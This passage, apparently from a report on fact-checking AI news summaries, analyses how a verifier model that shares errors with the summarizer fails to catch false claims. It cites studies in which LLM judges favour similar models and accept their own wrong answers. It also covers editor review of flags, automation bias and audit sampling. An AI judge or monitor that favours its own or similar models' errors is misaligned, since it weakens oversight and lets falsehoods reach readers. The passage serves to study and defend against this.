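Suppose that 30 of the 50 false claims come from misleading web pages that the verifier also finds, or from errors that both models learned in training. Suppose also that the verifier catches only 10% of these 30 but still catches 60% of the other 20.

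| | Separate errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 30 | 15 |
| False claims published | 20 | 35 |
| True claims held | 143 | 143 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 10% |
| False share of published claims | 2.4% | 4.2% |

When the verifier and the summarizer share errors, the gate reduces false claims only from 5% to 4.2% of those published, but it delays just as much accurate news. A benchmark might not reveal the problem, because the verifier could still catch 60% of false claims written by people or other models.

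Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this risk. They measured how similar two models are by how often they give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, beyond what their accuracy would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that the models are no more alike than two independent models with the same accuracy. The team then had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because better models tend to resemble good judges, but the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the team controlled for accuracy.

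As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate than the Llama model on multiple-choice versions of the questions, answering 41% correctly compared with 51%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The results are correlational, and the judges relied only on their own knowledge. A verifier that reads the original article is more likely to detect an error, even if it uses the same model as the summarizer.

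Other studies have found similar results. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. Verification helped most when the verifier came from a different family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models also favored their own wrong answers to questions about medical images, even when they weren't told the answers were their own.

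There is some evidence against this for newer models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the errors are independent. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, two models with independent errors and 10% error rates would overlap by only about 5%.

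Adding verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. If the first example had a second, fully independent verifier with the same error rates, and the gate held every claim that either verifier flagged, the number of false claims published would fall from 20 to 8. The number of true claims held would also rise, from 143 to about 264.

A majority vote would hold back fewer true claims, but it can be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

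Using a verifier from another company is sensible but not enough, because it could still have accepted the fake news site behind the Trump rabies story. The verifier should run its own search, and the newsroom should measure what share of its own summarizer's past errors the verifier catches.

### Human review of flagged claims

The simplest response to a flag is to send the claim to an editor. If the editor always judged correctly, the gate in the first example would eventually publish all 950 true claims and only 20 false ones.

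However, at an assumed five minutes per check, the 173 flags on an ordinary day take more than 14 hours to review, or about 29 minutes for every false claim stopped. The chaotic event produces 285 flags, which take almost 24 hours to review, when editors have the least time to spare.

An editor with time to check only 50 of the 173 flagged claims would find about nine of the 30 false ones by choosing at random. The gate should therefore sort its flags by p × F, so that a doubtful accusation comes before a doubtful attendance figure. It also needs a rule for claims that nobody checks. Publishing them automatically would undo much of the gate's benefit, while holding them indefinitely would suppress news, most of it accurate.

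False alarms are also a problem in computer security. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes software that looks for malicious computer commands. It produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, and they warn that these can flood analysts and hide real attacks. They still prefer extra false alarms to missed attacks, if people are available to sort through the alarms. In the citation test, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger likewise conclude that false alarms limit where a verifier can be used, because a person has to check every flag.

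Editors may also trust the verifier too much, a tendency known as automation bias. One cause is the base-rate fallacy, in which people focus on a tool's low false alarm rate and forget how rare its target is. An editor who hears that the verifier wrongly flags only 15% of true claims might assume that a flagged claim is 85% likely to be false. On an ordinary day, the likelihood is 17%. Showing editors how often recent flags were right would be more useful than giving them the false alarm rate.

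Too much trust in the claims that pass is more dangerous, because nobody may look at them again. Suppose editors used to read all 1,000 claims and caught 70% of the false ones, so that 15 got through. After the newsroom installs the gate, they read only the flagged claims. Even if they judge every one of those correctly, 20 false claims now reach readers, so the summaries are less accurate, although the editors have much less work. If the editors kept reading everything as carefully as before, only about six would get through, provided that the verifier's misses were no harder for them to spot than other errors.

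That last condition may not hold. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and language models detect planted errors in written reasoning. Both were worse at spotting missing premises than contradictions or invented content. The test did not use news, but a lost caveat is also an omission, so an editor may overlook the same missing "reportedly" as the verifier. Reviewers would be more likely to catch the omission if the gate showed them the summary next to the source passage, with any caveats highlighted, before revealing the verdict.

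A newsroom can test its reviewers by mixing in claims it knows to be false. Editors also need to check a random sample of the claims the verifier approves to find out what it misses. On an ordinary day, 100 approved claims would contain only two or three false ones, so a reliable estimate could take weeks of sampling.
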